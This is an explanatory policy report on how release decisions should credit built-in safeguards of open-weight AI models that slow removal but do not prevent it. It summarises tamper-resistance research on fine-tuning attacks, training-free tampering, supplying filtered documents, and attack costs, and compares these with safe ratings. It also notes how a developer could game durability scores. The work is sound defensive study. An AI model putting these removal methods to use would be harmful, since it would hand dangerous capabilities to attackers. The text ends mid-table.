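# How release policies should credit AI safeguards that delay removal but do not prevent it

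## What it means to credit a removable safeguard

Developers of large AI models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some developers also publish their models, so anyone can download a copy, run it privately, and retrain it until it no longer refuses. With most current safeguards, this retraining is quick and cheap, and a good deal of research now goes into protections that would make it slow and expensive. No existing protection makes it impossible. A developer or government deciding whether to allow a model's release therefore has to judge how much credit to give a protection that will hold for a while and then fail.

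Suppose a developer's new model could give real help to someone planning a biological attack, but refuses to. The developer's tests suggest that a competent team would need some months to remove the refusals. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, publish it, or widen access in steps, starting with vetted users. Governments have mostly left this choice to developers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting published models, but recommended building the capacity to act later. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes most of its models, announced in December 2026 that it would approve hosted service and public download separately.

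### Weights, safeguards and guardrails

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission matters little for safeguards, because an attacker needs only the weights to change the model.

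The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusals, and then it counts as tampering, which means changing the weights or internal workings to remove a safeguard.

A service-side guardrail is a filter or monitor that the provider runs around the model on its own servers, so it does not cover copies that others download and run themselves. A built-in safeguard is part of the weights and is present in every copy. Developers can ship filters alongside open weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes these as trivial to disable and useful mainly against accidents and unsophisticated users. A decision to release open weights therefore has to rest on the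 built-in safeguards.

Built-in safeguards also vary in how hard they are to remove. Refusal training teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge it still has, while filtering the training data keeps the model from learning much of that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, which current attackers can undo in minutes. An attacker can still try to teach a filtered model what it missed, or give it the missing documents at the time of use.

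### Why publication is final

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that a developer that hosts a model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. The developer loses all of these abilities as soon as it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back.

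Hosting sites can delist a model after its release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined users can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a weak safeguard by issuing a better version, because nobody has to install it.

Once someone removes a model's safeguard, others can share the unsafeguarded copy. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched the model-hosting site Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to March 2026 and found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, along with 8,164 repackaged versions that run more easily on ordinary hardware. Different people mostly do the two jobs, and only 24 per cent of those who remove safeguards also repackage models. Taking down an original therefore leaves the repackaged versions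 online. The exact totals deserve some caution because they count repositories that a language model sorted, but takedowns would have this limitation even if the totals were somewhat wrong.

A developer that overestimates a built-in safeguard cannot correct the mistake after publishing the model, whereas it can tighten a guardrail on its own servers that proves too weak. How much credit a built-in safeguard receives should reflect this difference.

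### No credit, full credit and the figures between

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protective measure, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that most mature safety-critical industries use these two levels to judge whether a system is acceptable. Credit is the reduction from inherent to residual risk that a decision-maker grants because a safeguard is present. Credit is harder to assign to a removable safeguard because the residual risk changes once the safeguard is removed.

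*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's effective danger by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests with which it complies. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on the test, and complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests with its safeguard in place and 95 per cent once the safeguard is removed. On a scale of 0 to 100, its effective danger is 4 before removal and 76 after. The paper calls the difference, here 72, the safety gap.

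The decision-maker needs one figure to compare with a limit. Write *c* for the fraction of the gap that the safeguard earns:

assessed risk = 76 − *c* × 72

Full credit (*c* = 1) gives 4, and no credit (*c* = 0) gives 76. If the limit for release is 50, half credit allows release (40) and quarter credit blocks it (58), even though the model is the same. The amount of credit also matters more for more capable models. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two model families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened as the models grew.

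A developer that tests an open-weight model only in the form it plans to release is in effect giving the model's safeguards full credit, though few people explicitly defend doing so. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in the public reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek that the companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did run such tests before it released its gpt-oss models that August.

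The opposite position has strong support among people who write guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues propose that developers measure what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and reserve unrestricted release for models whose risk is broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed. A rule that gives removable safeguards no credit is hard to game, and it suits a world in which one successful removal can supply everyone with the stripped model. But a safeguard that costs a million dollars to defeat gets the same credit as one that costs fifty dollars, so the rule gives developers no reason to build the better one.

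Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, supplies a formal argument for something in between. The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip the safeguards and lose nothing by them. Opportunistic users are another matter, and some of them stop at the obstacle. Releasing with safeguards then beats releasing without them when this quantity is positive:

(δ*m* − β*fd* − Δ*b*) / ρ + Δ*I*

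Here *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. The term β*fd* is the protection lost because safeguards also hinder defenders, such as people looking for software flaws to fix. Δ*b* is the other benefits lost, ρ is the discount rate that turns yearly flows into a present value, and Δ*I* is any reduction in permanent losses. So a safeguard that every serious attacker can remove may still have value. But the result only compares two ways of publishing, and a safeguard can improve a release that still should not happen.

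### Three things people call durability

A safeguard's durability is how much effort of a stated kind it withstands before it fails a stated test. In practice, people use the word for three different quantities.

One is removal cost, meaning the money, time and skill that a single attacker needs to defeat the safeguard and restore the dangerous capability. In an early and much-cited example, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. That sum leaves out the researchers' expertise. Removal cost is the quantity that laboratories can measure before release, which probably explains why it dominates the technical literature.

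A safeguard's protected period is the calendar time from the model's release until a given class of attacker can use the model without the safeguard. Its length depends on the fastest capable person who is willing to share, and on any tools that appear in the meantime. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly stripped models a month until late 2025, when software arrived that automated the work and the rate rose to about 338 a month. New tools can therefore shorten a protected period after release, even if the model doesn't change.

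The last is deterrence, the share of would-be attackers who give up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Some indirect evidence suggests that small obstacles matter. 10a Labs also counted software projects built on unsafeguarded models, and found that their number began to grow rapidly in mid-2025, when such models became easier to download, some months before the supply of models surged. Inconvenience seems to have held people back more than scarcity did. But only a quarter of those projects were explicitly malicious, and people with a serious purpose may be more patient than hobbyists. Commey sets deterrence at 62 per cent in the baseline case, as an illustrative assumption, and holds it constant over time. A constant rate is hard to reconcile with the spread of stripped copies, because a user who could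 never have removed a safeguard can easily download a model that lacks one.

These quantities can vary independently. Suppose removal costs $500,000. If an intelligence service pays this in the third week and keeps the result to itself, casual users may face an intact safeguard for years. If enthusiasts pay it and post the result, everyone else only has to download it.

They also lead to different credit for the same model. The model discussed earlier scores 4 with its safeguard and 76 without it. If the safeguard lasts six months of a two-year planning horizon, and harm would otherwise accrue evenly, the average score is 58, which is over the limit of 50. If the safeguard permanently turns away 62 per cent of attackers, and all attackers are equally dangerous, the average is 31 and the model passes. A removal cost in dollars can't be converted into an average score without knowing who would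 pay it. A claim that a safeguard is "durable" is therefore of little use to a decision-maker unless it states which quantity is meant and for which attacker.

### Four classes of attacker

Developers' descriptions of attackers are often too vague for this purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected these descriptions from the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Some mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. The company Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

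Better-specified tiers exist. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. The research organisation RAND has five tiers, drawn up for the theft of secret weights. One of them, in Zhang's summary, is a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Four classes cover most of the same ground:

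| Class | Typical means | Likely route to an unsafeguarded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Ready-made software, no ability to alter weights | Downloads a copy that someone else has stripped |
| Small group with a modest budget | One or a few skilled people, some weeks, around $10,000 | Removes weak safeguards itself, waits for others to remove strong ones |
| Well-funded organisation | Professional engineers, months of work, perhaps $1 million or more | Removes most safeguards directly |
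| State | Expertise, data and computing to match the developer's | Removes the safeguard, or uses a model of its own |

The classes are not independent. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users need no skill. A safeguard's value against casual users therefore depends partly on whether better-equipped people share the models they have modified.

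### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other models, textbooks and search engines already make possible. It sets an upper limit on how much any safeguard can be worth.

Suppose anyone can download, for free, an older model that scores 60 and has already had its safeguard removed. Removing the new model's safeguard would then raise an attacker's best available score from 60 to 76. The safeguard therefore protects 16 points, although the gap measured on the new model alone is 72. If the older model scored 80 on the same tasks, the new safeguard would protect nothing, however hard it was to remove.

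The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several in current use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and its competitors' models. They describe a "boiling frog" problem with baselines that move with the market. Each release looks like a small step from the one before, but the steps add up, so three increases of 16 points make a total increase of 48. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' policies go further and allow weaker protections once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

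Removable safeguards contribute to this process. When one fails, anyone can obtain the stripped model, and under a moving baseline the next release is compared with it. The next developer can then correctly report a low marginal risk, in part because an earlier safeguard did not last.

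## How long current model safeguards last and how that is measured

Researchers measure how long a safeguard lasts by training a protected model on material chosen to remove the safeguard and recording how much training it takes before the dangerous capability returns. They usually count in steps, where one step is a small adjustment of the model's weights after it has processed a batch of text. Developers of safeguards have claimed resistance to 10,000 steps, while outside testers have usually broken safeguards within a few hundred. Part of that difference arises because some kinds of safeguard hold better than others, and the rest comes from how people set up the tests.

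### How the main safeguards work

In ordinary refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses reliably. The model still has the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. Many researchers have tried to make this harder. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen such defences by aim. Twelve are meant to stop further training from making the model harmful, in some cases by simulating an attack during training and penalising the model if the attack succeeds. The other three are meant to leave the model mostly useless if someone trains it towards harm.

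Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. After the main training, the developer alters the model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity, while its handling of other subjects stays roughly the same. Much of the knowledge seems to survive, because a little further training usually brings it back.

When a developer filters a subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the whole subject. But if the filter turns out to be badly designed, the developer may have to train the whole model again.

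The first three estimates in the table below come from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field. The last comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the UK AI Security Institute's result on filtering.

| Safeguard | What the attacker has to do | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|
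| Ordinary refusal training | Reverse a habit | Often dozens of steps (Casper and colleagues) |
| Refusal training hardened against tampering | Reverse a habit that resists change | At best several hundred steps in outside tests (Casper and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | Bring back knowledge that is partly still there | Dozens to several hundred steps (Casper and colleagues) |
| Filtering of training data | Teach the subject | Still resistant when the test ended at 10,000 steps (O'Brien and colleagues) |

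Results depend a good deal on who runs the test. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best result when others attack the defence is several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still gave that estimate in August 2026. The filtering result in the last row comes from the filter's developers.

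### Deep Ignorance, step by step

A durability test needs a model, a capability that the safeguard should block, a data and compute budget for the attacker, a rule for when to stop, and a score at which the safeguard counts as having failed.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, since filtering has to come before training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological vocabulary, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

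The capability was factual knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The team measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

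To attack the safeguard, the team fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 scientific documents about the subject. This came to about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The researchers ended the test after the second pass, so it did not establish how many steps the safeguard could withstand before failing.

The team compared accuracy on the two sets of questions across models rather than setting a fixed failing score. The comparison group included the unfiltered model and models protected by circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method, with and without extra training against simulated attacks.

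Before any attack, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the second set of questions, and the team found no loss of general ability. Under hostile fine-tuning, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. This is a practical advantage because people often fine-tune open models for harmless reasons. The filtered models did worse when the researchers interfered directly with their internal activity on the multiple-choice questions. The same interference failed on the second set, so the team suspects that it mostly improved the models' guessing.

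The team also tested what happens when someone gives a filtered model the missing documents. It wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly even though the abstract contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. Every defence failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

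How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool that can find the right paper could use the paper without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search a subject better than novices do. If the same is true of models, a model without knowledge of the subject would remain a poor research assistant even with access to the relevant papers, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. A model that can explain a hard paper to a beginner might still help considerably.

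The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. The models were small, handled only text, had not been trained as chat assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Answering questions about proxy knowledge is also quite different from helping a person build a weapon. Attacks stronger than those the team tried probably exist. Filtering also seems to do little to reduce toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, perhaps because neither depends on particular facts. The team also tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

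### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal training much more broadly. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences built in. Two of the attacks imitate harmless customisation, six deliberately train the model towards harm, and one interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs.

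For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, as a determined attacker would. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing reply. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Harm scores can be misleading without this condition, because an attack can also damage the model's general ability. The setting with the highest harm score for one model, Qwen3-8B, cut its general accuracy from 59 per cent to 18, and a model that badly damaged is probably little help to anyone.

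All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, and undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made only a modest difference. Scores averaged 0.84 across models under the harshest of the six kinds of deliberate attack and 0.76 under the mildest.

The defences are hard to rank because so few of them did anything. The team tested the five ready-made defended models, and also applied seven defences itself to three base models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no added defence, the average score under malicious attack was 0.85. The results for the defences fall into rough groups:

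| Defence | Harmfulness after malicious attack | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models | MMLU-Pro score of 0.18 in the ready-made version, against 0.45 undefended |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Smaller |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on Llama models | MMLU-Pro score down to between 0.07 and 0.09 |

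TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, does slightly better, but the model lost more than half its general score, so a developer would be unlikely to want to release it. CRL's ready-made version did reduce the harm from benign fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26, which offers some protection against accidents.

Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller trials on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, and both scored higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts under the same attack. These trials used only one or two kinds of tampering, but they provide no evidence that size alone protects a model's refusals. TamperBench did not test filtering, so its results don't contradict Deep Ignorance.

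### How the set-up changes the answer

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the strength of the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their work with a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. After they tuned the Booster defence to this attack, it cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences in this trial. A developer who published only the first result would give an accurate figure but omit that the defence failed against a stronger attack.

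The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. *Bergson* (2026) describes fine-tuning a filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, most of them about hazardous biology, and then repeating the training without a tenth of the tokens. Leaving out the most influential tenth hurt the model's learning 21 times as much as leaving out a random tenth. An attacker with well-chosen material might therefore need far fewer tokens than a test with ordinary material suggests.

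The clearest evidence on the stopping rule comes from Zloczower and colleagues, who tested six defences on four models by training for 3,375 steps, without adapting the attack to any defence. By the end, all 72 defended runs had produced a more harmful model than the one released. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest of three training intensities, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, and the undefended model scored 0.528. Stopping the test early could have made several of these defences look successful.

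The one real exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model began with much lower general ability than the undefended one (0.425 against 0.664). In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and for at most 3,375 steps, so VAA might fail under a longer attack.

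Defenders can respond by training against longer simulated attacks, but this seems to have limits. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one defence improved quickly as its simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but little beyond that. An attacker can also run a longer attack than the one the defender chose before release.

The effects of the model, the subject and the failing score are harder to separate, because researchers tend to change them together. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted a safeguard as beaten once the attacked model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Their best filter removed individual words and phrases, and undoing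 it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents, the method used in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as many. A regulator therefore can't assume that the tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance will hold for other models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) used the same stand-in and a similar failing score. Its filtered model, with about a billion parameters, failed after roughly 100,000 tokens, while Deep Ignorance's filtered models withstood 3,000 times as much text. Both figures are correct, but the two tests measured different things. Much of the difference probably comes from how each test defined failure, since a model can learn to predict medical prose without learning enough medicine to answer questions. Model size and the breadth of the subject may explain some of the rest.

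Glarou and Jaggi went beyond filtering by pushing the model, at regular intervals during training, away from the medical documents that the filter had removed. This raised the number of tokens an attacker needed to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold. If the trend continued, large models would benefit most, but the models developers release are often tens or hundreds of times larger than any in this experiment.

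Whether filtering works at all can also depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering holds up well when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics. They also note that one attempt to filter OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. It is still unclear whether filtering works for offensive hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend systems.

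In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic challenge, arguing that taking information out of a model doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Its simplest example is a model with a single weight *a*. Given an input *x* of either 1 or −1, the model should output *x* but outputs *ax*. With *a* = 0, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The model's error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then always gives the right answer.

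Real models are far more complex, so the team also tested the Deep Ignorance models. It rewrote the filtered model's weights without training it or changing its answers. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model as released answered 45 per cent of new questions correctly, the rewritten one 54 per cent, and the unfiltered model 60 per cent. On the material used in the attack, the rewritten model did as well as the unfiltered one. The paper's introduction treats Deep Ignorance's durability as an artefact. That goes too far, because the evidence is three short runs in which the gap on new questions narrowed but did not close. The paper's discussion section is more careful and accepts that filtering can still slow an attack.

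The reverse experiment may matter more for policy. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly, and it then did worse on new questions than the filtered model as released. A developer could presumably use the same method to earn a good durability score for a model with no protection, and an attacker who recognised the method could reverse it with little effort.

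### Tampering that takes no steps

Other work from 2026 shows that an attacker can often avoid a long training run. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known techniques against two published defences and raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly under 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that three open-weight models gave substantially more harmful answers after tampering that involved no training.

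Counting the training steps needed to remove a safeguard misses attacks that involve no training. For a safeguard based on refusal, a high step count is therefore weak evidence of durability unless the developer also reports how the model withstands easier kinds of tampering. Models with filtered training data should be less vulnerable to these attacks, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore the knowledge that was filtered out. An attacker can more easily get around filtering by supplying the missing text, so a filtered model needs to be tested with relevant documents provided, as well as with fine-tuning.

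One recent defence makes a model's answers unreliable after its safeguards are removed, but does not prevent the removal. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained eight models to give fluent answers with critical mistakes once someone strips out their refusals. Between 51 and 90 per cent of the answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. With 64 attempts at each prompt, an attacker recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of prompts on one model, and considerably more on some others. The evaluation focuses on attackers who have no trustworthy source to check the answers against, which probably describes amateurs better than professional teams. A sensible measure for this kind of safeguard would be the error rate that remains after a stated amount of checking, and the number of steps needed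 to remove the refusals would matter little.

### Steps, tokens, hours and dollars

Even among attacks that involve training, the amount of work in a step varies. In Deep Ignorance, one step covered about 30,000 tokens of scientific text, while in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, one step covered eight harmful requests with their answers. Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare 10,000 steps of the first kind with 3,375 of the second. They are useful for comparing defences within one experiment, where everything else stays the same.

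Token counts are somewhat better, because they measure how much text the attacker used. But the computation needed per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so processing 300 million tokens takes about ten times as much computation on a model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 7 billion. Token counts also don't measure how hard the text was to find.

Some of the most impressive figures measure a model's ability at release rather than the effort needed to attack it. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown from their best filter, meaning that the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much compute to teach the model what was filtered out.

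The time needed to remove a safeguard depends on the attacker's equipment. The attack in Deep Ignorance took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, and someone with more chips could finish sooner. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps might take only minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 17 hours unless the attacker has a smaller job or much more hardware. Computing time also excludes the weeks a person might spend collecting data and finding settings that work.

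All of these costs can be added up in dollars. If an attacker rents chips at $3 an hour, one run of the Deep Ignorance attack costs about $100 in computing, and trying 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack, costs about $4,000. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since anyone equipped to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the greater obstacle, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would delay anyone for long, and nobody seems to have measured that delay for a real weapons subject.

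A dollar figure still needs a description of the attacker it assumes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) prices a different kind of attack, in which someone searches for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, but it illustrates the problem. It calculates two prices for the same model: one for an attacker who screens ideas cheaply before testing them fully, and one for an attacker who pays for the full test every time.

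For a release decision, the most useful figure is therefore the cost in dollars for a named class of attacker, with separate entries for data, computing and skilled labour. The developer should also publish the steps, tokens and chip-hours, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change. Separate entries matter because an attacker may be able to afford one item but not another. A small group with $10,000 could afford the computing for the Deep Ignorance attack many times over, but perhaps not the data. If someone else had already posted the data, the same group could afford the whole attack. The Deep Ignorance attack did not defeat the filter within its budget, so the true cost of removal could be higher than these sums. It could also be lower, if the researchers missed a better attack.

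## How safes, locks and seals are rated

Safe makers face the same problem as developers of open-weight models, because a skilled person with enough time can get into any safe. Testing bodies therefore measure how long a safe resists named tools. In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) explains that safes differ in how long it should take to get in, what resources are needed and what evidence is left behind. Blaze, a computer scientist, considered the safe trade's descriptions of attackers far more sophisticated than those in computing.

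### Minutes against named tools

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation, publishes UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes. The current edition, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), sorts safes with combination locks by the tools testers use and the surfaces they attack. In the class names, TL stands for tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. X6 means testers may attack all six sides. A list from UL (2009) has one class that adds explosives, TXTL-60X6.

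| Class | Tools | Surfaces attacked | Net working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand and electric tools | Door and front face | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | Hand and electric tools | Door and front face | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | Door and front face | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-30X6 | Tools and torches | All six sides | 30 minutes |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | All six sides | 60 minutes |

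Net working time is much shorter than the time a burglary would take. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is in contact with the safe, so it stops whenever the testers change a drill bit. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the TL-15 test as an attack by two skilled people with tools that include grinding points, pressure-applying devices and drills up to half an inch across.

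According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, entry for TL-15 and TL-30 safes means opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole right through the door or front face. A round hole that size is about seven centimetres across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it. A safe therefore fails the test somewhat before a burglar could empty it.

Testers attack only the front of a TL-30 safe, so the rating does not cover the sides or the back. For TL-15 safes, Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* explains that the standard instead sets a minimum construction for the body, equivalent to an inch of steel. If the back of such a safe is exposed, its owner can rely on that minimum, but no test has measured how long the back would resist an attack.

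The rating also doesn't cover attacks that work out the combination. A TL-15 safe may have a UL Group 2 lock, which Blaze describes as secure only against non-experts. Someone who has practised working out combinations can often open a formidable-looking safe without leaving evidence. Refusal defences that slow down fine-tuning but fail against tampering that involves no training have a similar weakness.

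### Resistance units

The European standard, EN 1143-1, combines time and tools in a single number. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 text. The standard's basic measure is the resistance unit, which equals one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0.

A tool's coefficient reflects how likely it is to give the burglar away, through noise, smoke or fumes. Its basic value reflects the difficulty of obtaining it, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it well. After each attack, the testers calculate:

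resistance value = (total tool time in minutes × highest coefficient) + sum of basic values

Suppose testers get through a safe wall in 12 minutes with a fairly quiet tool that has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10. (The tool values in this example are invented.) The attack scores 12 × 5 + 10, or 70 units. On a second safe of the same design, they use a louder tool, with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20, and get through in 6 minutes. This attack scores 6 × 10 + 20, or 80 units. The faster attack scores higher because a burglar using the louder tool would be more likely to be discovered.

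The lower result determines the grade. Grade II requires at least 50 units before the testers gain partial access, and Grade III requires 80, so this safe could reach only Grade II. The scale for safes runs up to Grade X, which requires 900.

Partial access means a hole wide enough for a disc 125 millimetres across, which is roughly enough for an arm. Complete access means an open door or a hole wide enough for a 350-millimetre disc. Each grade has a separate and usually higher minimum for complete access, which is 80 units for Grade II and 1,350 for Grade X. With both minimums, a buyer can distinguish a safe's resistance to a burglar reaching in for one item from its resistance to one taking everything.

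Before the test, the team studies the safe and its technical drawings, and it may try out attacks. The standard requires the team to choose the tools and plan of attack most likely to produce the lowest score. The team must also switch off features such as time locks if they would raise the score, and include any optional features that could lower it. These rules prevent a manufacturer from earning a good grade by submitting an unusually strong example or drawing an unimaginative tester. They would be just as useful for model safeguards, since defences that look strong in their developers' own tests have mostly done badly when outsiders attacked them.

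EN 1143-1 also handles locks better than the TL classes. Testers may not pick or manipulate the lock during the tool attack, but every grade requires a lock certified to a separate standard. Grade I requires one Class A lock, and Grade X requires two of the stronger Class C locks. A manufacturer therefore can't earn a high grade for a safe with thick walls but a weak lock.

The standard's introduction states that the results depend on the skill of the testing team and that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests. A resistance value is therefore more useful for comparing two safes than for predicting how long a particular burglar will need.

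### Why secret entry has its own rating

The US government stores classified papers in containers that meet specifications from its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). These containers have up to three separate ratings. The figures below come from the GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001) and are in man-hours or man-minutes, so two people working for ten hours count as 20 man-hours.

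| Kind of entry | Evidence left behind | Class 5 container | Class 6 container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | Nothing that a qualified inspector could detect | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |
| Covert | Damage that an inspector would find but an ordinary user would miss | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
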